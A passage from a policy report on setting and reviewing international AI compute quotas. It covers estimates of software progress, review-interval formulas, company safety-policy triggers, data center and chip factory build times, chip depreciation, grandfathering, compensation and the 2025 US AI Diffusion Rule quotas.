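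Distillation creates a further accounting problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. This looks like a 30-fold gain in efficiency if one ignores the teacher's compute. If a quota counts that compute, as Casper and colleagues recommend, most of the gain disappears for the first model distilled from a teacher, but not for later models that reuse the same teacher. Distillation also cannot take a developer past the best available teacher. Microsoft was one of the two most efficient developers in Mertens and colleagues' data, alongside Nvidia, and was about 60 times as efficient as small developers. A likely reason is the heavy use of machine-written training text in its Phi models.

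Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7-fold covers only initial training. Reinforcement learning and other later stages have since become much more important. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Developers publish too little about the compute used in these later stages for anyone to estimate a reliable yearly trend. Because the older estimates leave these stages out, they are too low for current models.

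Benchmark scores, by contrast, can make the compute needed for a given capability seem to fall faster than it does. Developers can train for the tests themselves, so a small new model may match a large old one on the benchmark but do worse in ordinary use. Epoch AI lowers its estimate only slightly to account for this, because some of what models learn carries over to other tasks.

### Differences between laboratories

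Parker Whitfill has raised a more damaging objection to the 2024 estimate. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation attributes to compute gains that came from the methods, and the estimate of software progress is too low. If laboratories with small budgets work hardest at efficiency, the estimate is too high.

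Epoch AI, reporting the objection, writes that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 paper found, which would be about 12% a year rather than 2.7-fold. Mertens and colleagues allow for a fixed difference between companies and still get about 3.5-fold a year from their full sample, so Whitfill's extreme case is unlikely to be right for recent years. But they also find that some models use compute about 40 times as efficiently as others from the same company, even after allowing for release dates. An equation with a single line for software quality can't describe that variation well.

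### What a cap would do to the rate

When a method saves more compute at larger scale, measured progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models built with the same methods. Each is a transformer divided into specialist parts, only a few of which process each token. Compared with an LSTM, the series becomes 63% more efficient every year, entirely because the models get larger. But it is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every size, so against that baseline its yearly progress is zero.

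A cap on training compute could therefore slow software progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms produced perhaps a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, compared with a gain of thousands-fold at the scale of 2023. Developers barred from building larger models would miss the extra efficiency gains that come with size. Discoveries might slow as well, since a method that helps only in very large runs can look useless in small ones. In the extreme case, progress would fall to the 9% a year from gains that do not depend on scale, plus whatever better data contributed.

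The parties should not rely on this slowdown until they have measured it. Better data may save as much in small runs as in large ones. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the year before its review although training compute grew little. A cap set near the largest current runs would also let everyone below it keep scaling up, so a state with smaller models could gain from scale for years while the leader's runs stayed the same size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at several scales as the data that would settle how far progress depends on scale. A treaty body with access to laboratories could commission experiments to produce these estimates.

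### The price of running a model

The price of getting a given result from a trained model has also fallen quickly, though not necessarily at the same rate as software has improved. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens models used on several benchmarks by the price per token. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) put the fall at about 13-fold a year.

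Prices can fall for reasons unrelated to software, such as cheaper chips and competition between sellers. To remove these effects, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and host, where competition should keep prices close to costs, and divided the fall in those models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

Even that figure measures the compute needed to run a model, which can fall while the compute needed to train it rises. A developer who distills a large model into a small one uses more compute on training in total and less on each answer. Reasoning models do better for the same initial training but write far more tokens per answer. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) mainly wanted to estimate how fast the efficiency of running models improves. He pooled the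 threefold figure with three estimates from training and got a median of 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This figure is more useful for a quota on chips that mostly run finished models, while a ceiling on training requires the training rate.

### Faster matrix multiplication

Training a model is largely matrix multiplication, and in 2026 AI systems found ways to do this faster in principle. Andreas Maier described the proofs in two articles that autumn and winter. OpenAI proved that two very large n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 operations, compared with n^3 for the schoolbook method, and it also found the minimum for the Fourier transform, a common step in signal processing. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is a thousandth of n^3. But these formulas leave out a constant multiplier, and if the new method's multiplier is more than a thousand times the schoolbook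 method's, the new method saves no operations at that size. The estimates of software progress above include no gain from either proof. For evidence of a gain, a review body should look for a model that someone has trained to the same score with fewer operations.

### A range for setting quotas

A quota designer should plan for software progress of 3- to 10-fold a year and check that the arrangement still works at 2-fold and at 50-fold. The 3-fold figure suits a quota meant to control how fast the frontier advances, because it is close to what Mertens and colleagues found across the field and somewhat above the experimental result, which leaves out data. The 10-fold figure suits a ceiling on capability, where catch-up and later stages of training matter. Only three of MIRI's twelve lines fall faster than 50-fold a year, and the slope of one of those ranges from 1.2-fold to 10 million-fold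 depending on which single model one leaves out.

When a quota is meant to cap capability, underestimating the rate also does more harm than overestimating it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold a year, points out that dangerous models would first become trainable within the permitted compute, and later on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. At 3-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every seven and a half months. At 10-fold it halves in a little over three and a half months, and at 50-fold in about two.

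## Calculating how long a quota can stand between reviews

If the parties will accept a quota that permits up to twice the effective compute they agreed on, they have to reset it each time the compute needed for a given capability halves, so these halving times also serve as review intervals. For any other tolerance, they need a formula to calculate the interval.

### The basic rule

Call the yearly drift g, so that g = 3 means an unchanged quota permits three times as much effective compute after a year. After t years the drift is g^t. The parties choose a tolerance k, the largest drift they will accept, and the next review is due after T years, when the drift reaches k:

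**g^T = k, so T = ln k / ln g**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With g = 3 and k = 2, T is 0.693 / 1.099 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

| Yearly drift (g) | Interval for k = 2 | Interval for k = 10 | Drift after three years without a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 40 months | 8× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 25 months | 27× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months | 1,000× |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 6.7 months | 216,000× |

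Raising the tolerance fivefold, from 2 to 10, makes the interval between reviews only 3.3 times as long, because drift compounds.

These rates cover only software progress, so the table applies to quotas counted in training FLOP or rated performance. For a quota counted in chips, the parties have to multiply the software rate by the 1.6-fold yearly gain in performance per chip. Threefold software progress then gives a 4.8-fold drift per year, and a tolerance of 2 lasts 5.3 months instead of 7.6. Tenfold software progress gives a 16-fold drift per year, and the same tolerance lasts three months.

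Sastry and colleagues list periodic review of the controlled technologies among their safeguards for compute governance. If governments hold that review once a year, the drift just before each review equals g, so a yearly review is frequent enough only if the tolerance is at least g. Parties who tolerate a doubling can review yearly if progress is twofold, the slowest rate in the table. At threefold, the drift would reach 1.5 times their tolerance, and at tenfold, five times. A yearly review therefore suits parties who can tolerate a drift of 3 to 10.

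The interval also has to cover the review itself, since drift continues while reviewers collect data and governments negotiate. At tenfold progress, a three-month review alone produces a drift of 1.8. Parties with a tolerance of 2 would have to start the next review about two and a half weeks after the date of the figures used in the last one.

### Building a forecast into the quota

So far the quota has stood still between reviews. The parties could instead agree that it will tighten automatically at the rate they expect software to improve. If they expect threefold progress, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after a year, and the capability it permits would stay the same for as long as the forecast held. Only the error in the forecast then accumulates. With a forecast rate f and a true rate g, the quota is off by a factor of (g/f)^t after t years, and the interval becomes:

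**T = ln k / |ln(g/f)|**

The vertical bars mean that errors in both directions count. If progress is slower than forecast, the quota becomes stricter than the parties intended.

Suppose the schedule assumes threefold progress and the truth is tenfold. The error grows 3.3-fold a year and reaches a factor of two in about seven months. That is slightly sooner than an unchanged quota would drift twofold if progress really were threefold. The table gives the time until the quota is off by a factor of two, for several forecasts:

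| Forecast | True rate 2× | True rate 3× | True rate 10× | True rate 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (quota unchanged) | 12 months, too loose | 7.6 months, too loose | 3.6 months, too loose | 2.1 months, too loose |
| 3× | 21 months, too strict | No error | 6.9 months, too loose | 3.0 months, too loose |
| 5.5× | 8.2 months, too strict | 14 months, too strict | 14 months, too loose | 3.8 months, too loose |
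| 10× | 5.2 months, too strict | 6.9 months, too strict | No error | 5.2 months, too loose |

How long a quota can stand depends as much on uncertainty about the rate of software progress as on the rate itself. If the parties knew that progress was exactly tenfold a year, they could publish a schedule and would never need a review because of software. But Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold has an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold a year. If the true rate is at either end of that range, a schedule based on the best guess will be off by a factor of two in about five months.

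If the parties are confident that the rate lies between 3 and 10, their best forecast is about 5.5, the geometric mean. The error then takes at least 14 months to reach a factor of two, even if the true rate is at one end of the range. Halving the width of this range on a logarithmic scale would double that time. A treaty body might therefore lengthen the interval between reviews more by paying for better measurements of software progress than by persuading governments to tolerate more drift.

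A poor forecast can be worse than none. If the schedule assumes tenfold progress and actual progress is threefold, the quota is off by a factor of two after 6.9 months, compared with 7.6 months if the parties had left it alone. A forecast helps only if it is lower than the square of the true rate. But an overestimate makes the quota too strict rather than too loose, which parties who want a ceiling on capability may prefer. They could use the upper end of the range as their forecast and relax the quota at the next review if progress turned out to be slower, though companies would have less compute in the meantime.

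### The cost of reviewing

The basic rule takes the tolerance as given and ignores the burden of reviews, each of which costs money and reopens the bargaining between governments. A simple model weighs that burden against the harm from drift. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured either the burden or the harm.

Let each review cost K. Let the loss from an outdated quota be c × (ln drift)² per year, so that small drifts do little harm and large ones do much more. A drift of 4 costs four times as much per year as a drift of 2, since ln 4 is twice ln 2. With steady progress, ln drift is t × ln g, and the loss over one interval is:

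**c (ln g)² × (0² to T² summed over the interval) = c (ln g)² T³ / 3**

Adding the cost of the review and dividing by the length of the interval gives the average cost per year:

**K / T + c (ln g)² T² / 3**

The first term falls as the interval gets longer, and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

**−K / T² + 2c (ln g)² T / 3 = 0, so T = (3K / (2c (ln g)²))^(1/3)**

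Suppose a full year at a drift of 2 would do ten times as much harm as a review costs. The best interval is then 6.4 months at twofold progress, 4.7 months at threefold and 2.9 months at tenfold. Because of the cube root, the interval isn't very sensitive to the inputs. If reviews cost eight times as much, it only doubles, to 9.4 months at threefold progress and 5.7 at tenfold. Negotiators may therefore roughly agree on how often to hold reviews even if they disagree widely about their cost.

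Parties should also accept somewhat more drift when progress is fast. In the first example, the drift reaches 1.5 by the end of the interval at threefold progress and 1.7 at tenfold, because holding it to 1.5 would take too many reviews. At the best interval, the yearly cost of reviews is exactly twice the yearly loss from drift. A treaty body that spends less than twice that loss on reviews should hold them more often.

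The parties can lengthen the interval by making each new quota too strict at first, so that progress loosens it to the intended level halfway to the next review. This halves the errors and makes the best interval about 1.6 times as long. At threefold progress, the interval rises from 4.7 to 7.4 months, and each new quota starts about 30% below the intended level. Setting quotas this way works only if a quota that is too strict does no more harm than one that is too loose by the same amount.

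The model fits quotas meant to preserve a ratio or set a pace, where harm probably grows gradually. It is less suited to quotas meant to cap capability. If a particular amount of effective compute is enough to build a dangerous model, the harm stays small until a developer reaches that amount, then becomes very large. Parties that want to cap capability should choose a safety margin and use the basic rule.

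### A date or a threshold

Economists have studied a similar problem in shops. Changing prices is costly, so a shop leaves them alone while inflation makes them too low, and then raises them all at once. The expense is called a menu cost, after restaurants having to reprint their menus. In some models, the shop changes prices on fixed dates (time-dependent pricing), while in others it changes a price once the gap between the actual and ideal price is large enough (state-dependent pricing).

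If progress is steady, reviewing a quota on a scheduled date and reviewing it when drift reaches a threshold lead to the same dates, and the formula for T converts the threshold into a date. The two rules differ when the rate of progress changes. Suppose the parties tolerate a doubling in drift, expect threefold progress a year and schedule a review after 7.6 months, but progress speeds up to tenfold a year at the end of the third month. By the scheduled date, the drift is 3.2. Under the threshold rule, the review would have started after 5.2 months. If progress had slowed instead, the parties could have avoided an unnecessary review by using the threshold.

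The threshold rule also has drawbacks. Someone has to measure the drift continually, and published estimates differ so much that reviewers might dispute whether it had reached 2 or 5. Companies that keep their training methods secret could also delay a review by hiding their progress. A fixed date doesn't depend on anyone's measurements or honesty, so a sensible rule sets both a date and a threshold and holds the review at whichever comes first.

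### Triggers in company safety policies

Two AI companies have tried using triggers based on effective compute to decide when to test models for dangerous capabilities. This is much the same problem as deciding when to review a quota, since a finding that a model is safe also goes out of date as the company improves the model.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools. It suggested that riskier models might need tests at every twofold increase.

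The policy also included a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. In the worst case, a model would be just below the warning level at one test and have four times the effective compute at the next. It would still be below the danger level by a factor of 1.5, which allowed training to continue during the tests. A quota meant to cap capability could use the same arithmetic. With a margin of 6 and tenfold progress a year, the interval and the review together could last up to 9.3 months.

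Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger but changed the time-based one. A model now needed comprehensive testing if its effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The policy defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from training the baseline model with K times the compute. This definition covers the initial training. Anthropic used calendar time for later improvements because it did not yet have a metric for them.

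Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In the public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and that the extra time had improved the tests. In the cost model, doubling the interval is right if a proper review costs eight times as much as the parties had assumed. Anthropic also found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. A treaty body that relied on a margin would face the same difficulty.

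OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a stricter threshold. OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a "major algorithmic breakthrough" occurred. The framework did not define a breakthrough or set a fixed interval between tests, although the safety team was to report to management every month.

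Frontier developers would reach both thresholds quickly. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for frontier language models, and its software improves threefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It then doubles in about three months and quadruples in six. With tenfold software progress, it doubles in about two months and quadruples in a little over four. A quota that slowed hardware growth would give reviewers more time.

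OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the twofold trigger and tied testing to deployment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, major new agents used only internally, and updated or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI did not explain why it removed the trigger, but it wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before and release them more often, which would make a trigger based mainly on training compute less useful. The framework is due for review at least once a year.

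Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around public safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. In May 2026, Anthropic refined the rules for updates outside the regular cycle.

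OpenAI also combines scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events in the framework it uses to comply with AI laws. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, revises them when further training changes a model's capabilities, and assesses the whole framework at least once a year. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Such a rule needs no estimate of effective compute because it applies to every such run.

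A quota isn't tied to a single model or release that could trigger a review, so the trigger still has to be a measurement. The parties could agree to a review every six months, or as soon as the measured drift reaches 2. If progress were threefold a year, the six-month date would come first, with a drift of 1.7. At tenfold a year, the drift would trigger a review after 3.6 months. If the measurements did not detect the acceleration, the six-month date would still limit the drift to 3.2 at tenfold progress and 7.1 at 50-fold.

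## Fitting reviews to the time it takes to build data centers and chip factories

If quotas were reviewed every six months, a company building a large data center in the United States would go through about four reviews before it switched on the first chips, and a company building a chip factory there would go through six. A review schedule that suits the pace of software can therefore be far too fast for construction.

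### Construction times

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how long a 100-megawatt AI data center takes from project approval to its first working chips. The estimates include 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, before any delay from the war in Iran, and 42 months in Germany. They exclude early planning and land permits, and the paper allows another year for the rest of the site to start up. Much of the wait is for electricity. In the United States, the estimate is 18 months for a site that generates its own power and 30 months for one that waits for a grid connection.

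Gigawatt sites can go up about as fast as sites a tenth their size, because companies open them building by building. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, enough power for about a million US homes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the US figure at about three years, though he was arguing that China builds faster (Paoli, 2025).

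New power lines and other grid infrastructure take 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, compared with 1 to 3 years for a data center, according to *Electricity 2026* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Transformers can now take up to five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months before 2020, according to The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*. These waits delay data center openings. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects planned for 2025 ran late, and that the research firm Sightline Climate expected delays at 30% to 50% of projects in 2026. A developer may therefore not know which year's quota will apply when its data center opens.

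Suppliers usually deliver chips at the end of a data center's construction. Epoch AI allows about half a year to buy tens of thousands of them. The wait may be longer now, since the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory will last until at least the end of 2027.

Estimates for chip factories depend on when the clock starts. TrendForce cites research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology on 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from groundbreaking to production. Semiconductor Digest reports longer times from the construction company Exyte, which starts counting at permits and design. In months:

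| Place | AI data center, approval to first chips running | Chip factory, groundbreaking to production | Chip factory, permits and design to first production |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | – | – |
| United States | 24 | 24 | 38 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | – | – |
| South Korea | 40 | 20 | – |
| Germany | 42 | – | 34 (Europe) |
| Taiwan | – | 21 | 20 |
| Japan | – | 19 | – |

South Korea builds chip factories quickly and data centers slowly, so a single notice period for both would suit it badly. The Taiwanese figure of 20 months comes from a single very large factory. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders who do not work around the clock.

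A finished factory still needs time to reach full output. Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026* describes an SK hynix memory factory in South Korea that began commercial production in February 2026 at about 10,000 wafers a month (a wafer is a silicon disc that makers cut into chips). The company planned to reach 55,000 to 60,000 a month by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years in total, and a major upgrade of an existing one about two years.

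### The working life of a chip

An owner's loss when a quota falls depends on how much longer its chips would have been useful. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, which is called depreciation. In an example from *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), a $40,000 chip with a four-year life costs $10,000 a year.

The largest cloud companies depreciate their chips over five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is realistic, and National Law Review reports his estimate that the difference could exceed $176 billion in earnings over three years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives one to three years, but relies on an assessment by one unnamed Google architect.

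Records of actual use suggest a longer life for chips. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that cloud companies have retired older chips after seven to nine years, for reasons other than failure. At one US research center, staff replaced A100s at a rate of 0.36% a year and H100s at 0.82%. Those rates come from only six replaced chips, and the H100s had run for less than five months. Still, Goedecke reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server.

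A chip that works may still earn too little to justify its cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace chips every four years. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the longer lives in company accounts are unreasonable. A quota designer might assume that owners need four to six years to recover their money, and that the chips could keep running for several years after that.

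### When the quota changes faster than companies can build

Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. If the parties cut a quota before the chips arrive, the developer can lose up to $14 billion per gigawatt on buildings and equipment it can't use. If they cut it after delivery, the developer can also lose money on the chips.

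Even a quota that never changes can leave data centers partly empty. The rated performance per watt of leading chips rises about 34% a year, so a developer with a fixed TPP allowance needs less power each year to use it up. If it plans for 100 megawatts of today's chips but buys the chips on sale in two years, it will need only 56 megawatts.

Announcing a cut can also set off a rush to buy. Suppose a firm owns 60,000 chips under a limit of 100,000, and the parties announce that the limit will fall to 80,000 in a year. If every firm must then come down to 80,000, this one has little reason to buy more than another 20,000. If firms may keep whatever they own when the lower limit takes effect, it has reason to buy 40,000 before then, so a 20% cut in the limit would lead it to increase its stock by two-thirds. The memory shortage would prevent all firms from doing this at once, but those with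 the most money would still get their chips.

A firm that expects cuts can hoard parts as well as finished chips. The forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei had enough imported processors and memory for 1.1 million AI chips, which together would have about the same 16-bit speed as 350,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The post doesn't establish that Huawei was preparing for tighter controls. Still, a count of finished chips would miss this computing power, so inspectors would have to count processors and high-bandwidth memory too. Improved software also runs on old hardware, which helps hoarded chips keep their value.

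Chip factories are harder to finance than data centers under an unstable quota. A new factory costs more than $20 billion, by Exyte's figures, and has to sell chips for years to earn that back. Investors have already seen a compute limit dropped in less time than any country in the table takes to get a data center running. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the US government had withdrawn its January 2025 caps on compute exports by that July.

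### When the quota changes more slowly

Suppose the parties approve a data center today with an allowance of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and it opens in two years. If software progress is threefold a year, the site will open with 3² = 9 times the effective compute they approved, equivalent to 900,000 H100s using today's methods. If progress is tenfold a year, it will open with 100 times as much as they approved, equivalent to 10 million H100s.

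That assumes an allowance in rated performance. With an allowance in megawatts or in chips, the developer also gains from installing the best hardware on sale at opening:

| Allowance fixed at approval | Effective compute at opening, software 3× a year | Effective compute at opening, software 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rated performance | 9× | 100× |
| Megawatts | 16× | 180× |
| Number of chips | 23× | 256× |

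The longer a data center takes to build, the more out of date its approval is when it opens. On the German timetable of 42 months, an allowance set in rated performance would permit 47 times the approved effective compute at opening if training methods improve threefold a year, and about 3,200 times if they improve tenfold a year.

To keep the site at the effective compute they intended, the parties would have to let it open with only 11,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents if progress is threefold a year, or 1,000 if it is tenfold. They could reduce the developer's risk by approving the building at the start and the chips about six months before opening, when the developer has to order them. Effective compute would then drift by a factor of 1.7 between chip approval and opening at threefold progress, or 3.2 at tenfold. The developer would still risk the $14 billion per gigawatt for the building,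 but not the $30 billion for hardware.

### Notice periods and firm allocations

A notice period delays a quota cut until companies have had time to adjust. Its length should match what they have already committed to, which suggests about six months for chip orders, two years for data centers and four or five years for chip factories. But if progress is threefold a year, giving two years' notice of every cut means accepting a drift of at least 9-fold.

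Announcing a new quota in advance gives companies time to stock up on chips. The parties can discourage this by making the final limit apply to everyone, including owners who bought early, and by capping purchases during the notice period at the previous year's rate. They could also count every chip ordered after the announcement against the new quota, whatever the delivery date. Companies would then try to order before the announcement, so the negotiators would have to keep the figure secret until they published it.

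Alternatively, the parties could fix allocations for the next two years and publish provisional figures for the years after that. A developer could then order chips for a building already under construction and make a rough plan for the next one. But if software progress is somewhere between 3- and 10-fold a year, the amount of hardware that delivers a given effective compute in three years is uncertain by a factor of (10/3)³, or about 37. A lender would learn little from a range that wide. Provisional figures are more useful for a quota that preserves a ratio between states, because software progress shared by all of them doesn't change the ratio.

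Firm allocations tempt companies to claim more than they need, a problem electricity grids also have. The IEA notes that data centers often request larger grid connections than they initially use, and that projects totaling more than 2,500 gigawatts are stuck in queues worldwide. Grid operators can respond with stricter conditions for getting and keeping capacity. A treaty body could likewise cancel an allocation if its holder had not secured power and laid foundations by a set date. Some holders would then start building just to keep their place, so it may work better to require a deposit that they lose along with the allocation.

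### Protection for existing sites

Companies will ask the parties to exempt existing sites, a practice known as grandfathering. This keeps quotas from stranding these sites and makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also exempts most of the compute that the agreement is supposed to limit.

If protected sites hold 80% of a state's compute and the parties halve the allowance for everything else, the state's total falls by only 10%. Better methods make up for that in five weeks if software progress is threefold a year, and in less than two and a half weeks if it is tenfold. The protected share stays large because a quota slows new construction. In an open market, old sites would soon become a small part of the total. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

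How much the owner gains depends heavily on what the protection covers. If it covers particular chips, identified by serial number, the owner gains only from better software, which over four years still multiplies effective compute by 81 if software improves threefold a year and by 10,000 if it improves tenfold. If it covers a number of chips, the owner can also replace them with better ones, which multiplies effective compute by a further 6.6. If it covers a building and its power supply, replacing the chips multiplies it by a further 3.2 or so.

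The protection needs an end date, because waiting for protected chips to wear out would not solve this problem. At the H100 replacement rate that Zeoli cites, 95% of them would still be running after six years, unless failures became much more common with age. An end date four years after installation would match the replacement cycle that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, and would be shorter than the useful lives most large companies use in their accounts.

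The cut-off date also creates a loophole. Epoch AI treats visible land clearing as the start of construction, which is sensible for satellite tracking but would be a poor legal test, because a company could clear a few fields in the week before the deadline and claim protection for a gigawatt of planned capacity. Protecting only chips already installed is stricter and easier to check, but it leaves out developers with half-finished buildings, who would have a fair claim to compensation.

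### Compensation

Compensating owners for their losses would let the parties change the quota sooner. The cost would depend partly on how long chips last, which is disputed. Suppose a quota cut makes a gigawatt site's hardware, which cost $30 billion two years earlier, unusable. With equal yearly write-offs, the owner's loss would be $10 billion if the hardware has a three-year life, $15 billion if four years and $20 billion if six.

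Companies choose the period over which they write off their servers. National Law Review reports that in 2025 Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its estimate. A company expecting compensation would have a reason to lengthen its estimate, so the agreement should set the write-off schedule in advance. It should also exclude from compensation anything ordered after the parties announce a cut, because otherwise companies could buy chips to be paid for not using them.

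Postponing a site costs far less than canceling it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that delaying a 100-megawatt US data center by a year costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, and that a three-month delay costs about $178 million. Their model assumes that the site eventually earns the same revenue. If the parties need time to study a new risk, they may be able to afford to pay developers to open a year late even if they can't afford to buy them out.

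### Slow limits on stock, fast limits on use

The parties can also leave the buildings as they are and change what owners may do inside them. Many grid operators already offer a similar arrangement, called a non-firm connection, in which a customer gets connected sooner but accepts that the operator may limit its power use at certain times. The IEA estimates that such agreements could allow 750 to 900 gigawatts of waiting projects to connect. Under a compute quota, a company could build and fill a data center on the condition that the parties may, at short notice, lower the permitted size of a training run or the share of compute for research.

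An owner who is no longer allowed to train large models can still sell inference, and so loses some income but not the whole investment. The loss also shrinks as the chips age. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* argues that hardware bought for demanding training goes on to serve other uses, such as inference. Limits on use would therefore work well alongside protection for existing sites. Owners would keep their chips, but every site, old or new, would have to follow the current training limit.

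Checking such a limit is harder than counting chips. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model on practice tasks, which looks from outside like serving customers. Generating training data for another model looks the same. Inspectors would need access to the operator's software or logs, which companies and states will resist more than a visit to count chips.

A limit on use also lasts only as long as the owner obeys it. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 30% utilization would need 39 days, so inspectors who visit every month would probably catch a forbidden run in progress. If better software cuts the compute required threefold each year, the same chips would need a little over four days in two years' time. If it cuts the compute tenfold each year, they would need about nine hours. In either case, the run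 could start and finish between visits.

The parties therefore still need a limit on the stock of chips, and it has to tighten over time, but ordinary retirement is too slow to achieve this. If a state's chips are evenly spread in age and owners retire them after four years, a complete ban on replacements cuts the stock by a quarter in the first year. Offsetting a threefold improvement in software would take a cut of two-thirds. Unless the parties make owners switch off working chips, they have to make up the difference with tighter limits on use and more frequent inspections.

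## Announcing several years of quotas in advance

Governments could give builders more certainty by publishing quotas several years ahead. The United States tried this in January 2025 with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set quotas through the end of 2027. The framework is the only detailed set of country compute quotas that any government has written into law.

### The same quota for most countries

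BIS, the US export-control agency, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive advanced AI chips without individual licenses. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could expect BIS to refuse them licenses. Every other country got the same quota, so Iceland could import as much as India. That quota was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

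With that quota, a country could import roughly 50,000 H100s for about $1.5 billion at 2023 prices. If it bought GB300s instead, it could import only about 13,200, for around $550 million.

The quota was a single limit for all three years. BIS would add up the TPP it had licensed to a country since the start of 2025, approve applications by default until the total reached the quota, and refuse them after that. A country whose government gave the United States suitable assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%.

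Because BIS counted the quota in TPP, only better software would have loosened it, by a factor of 27 over three years at threefold yearly progress and 1,000 at tenfold. The table converts the main limits in the framework into H100s, then shows how many H100s running the software of January 2025 would match them at the end of 2027:

| Limit | H100s permitted, early 2025 | H100s permitted, end of 2027 | Equivalent with 2025 software, progress 3× a year | Equivalent with 2025 software, progress 10× a year |
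|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country quota | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.35 million | 50 million |
| One approved company in one country | 40,000 | 320,000 | 8.6 million | 320 million |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 1,700 | 46,000 | 1.7 million |

The last row is the yearly exemption of 26.9 million TPP for small orders. At threefold progress, a year's worth of exempt chips would be almost as useful by the end of 2027 as a whole country's quota was at the start of 2025. Small orders did not count toward the country quota, so ten buyers who each used the full exemption for three years would together have received slightly more than the country's quota.

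### Rising quotas for approved companies

Companies that passed a security review had their own quotas for each country in which they operated. These rose every quarter:

| Quarter | Million TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
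| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

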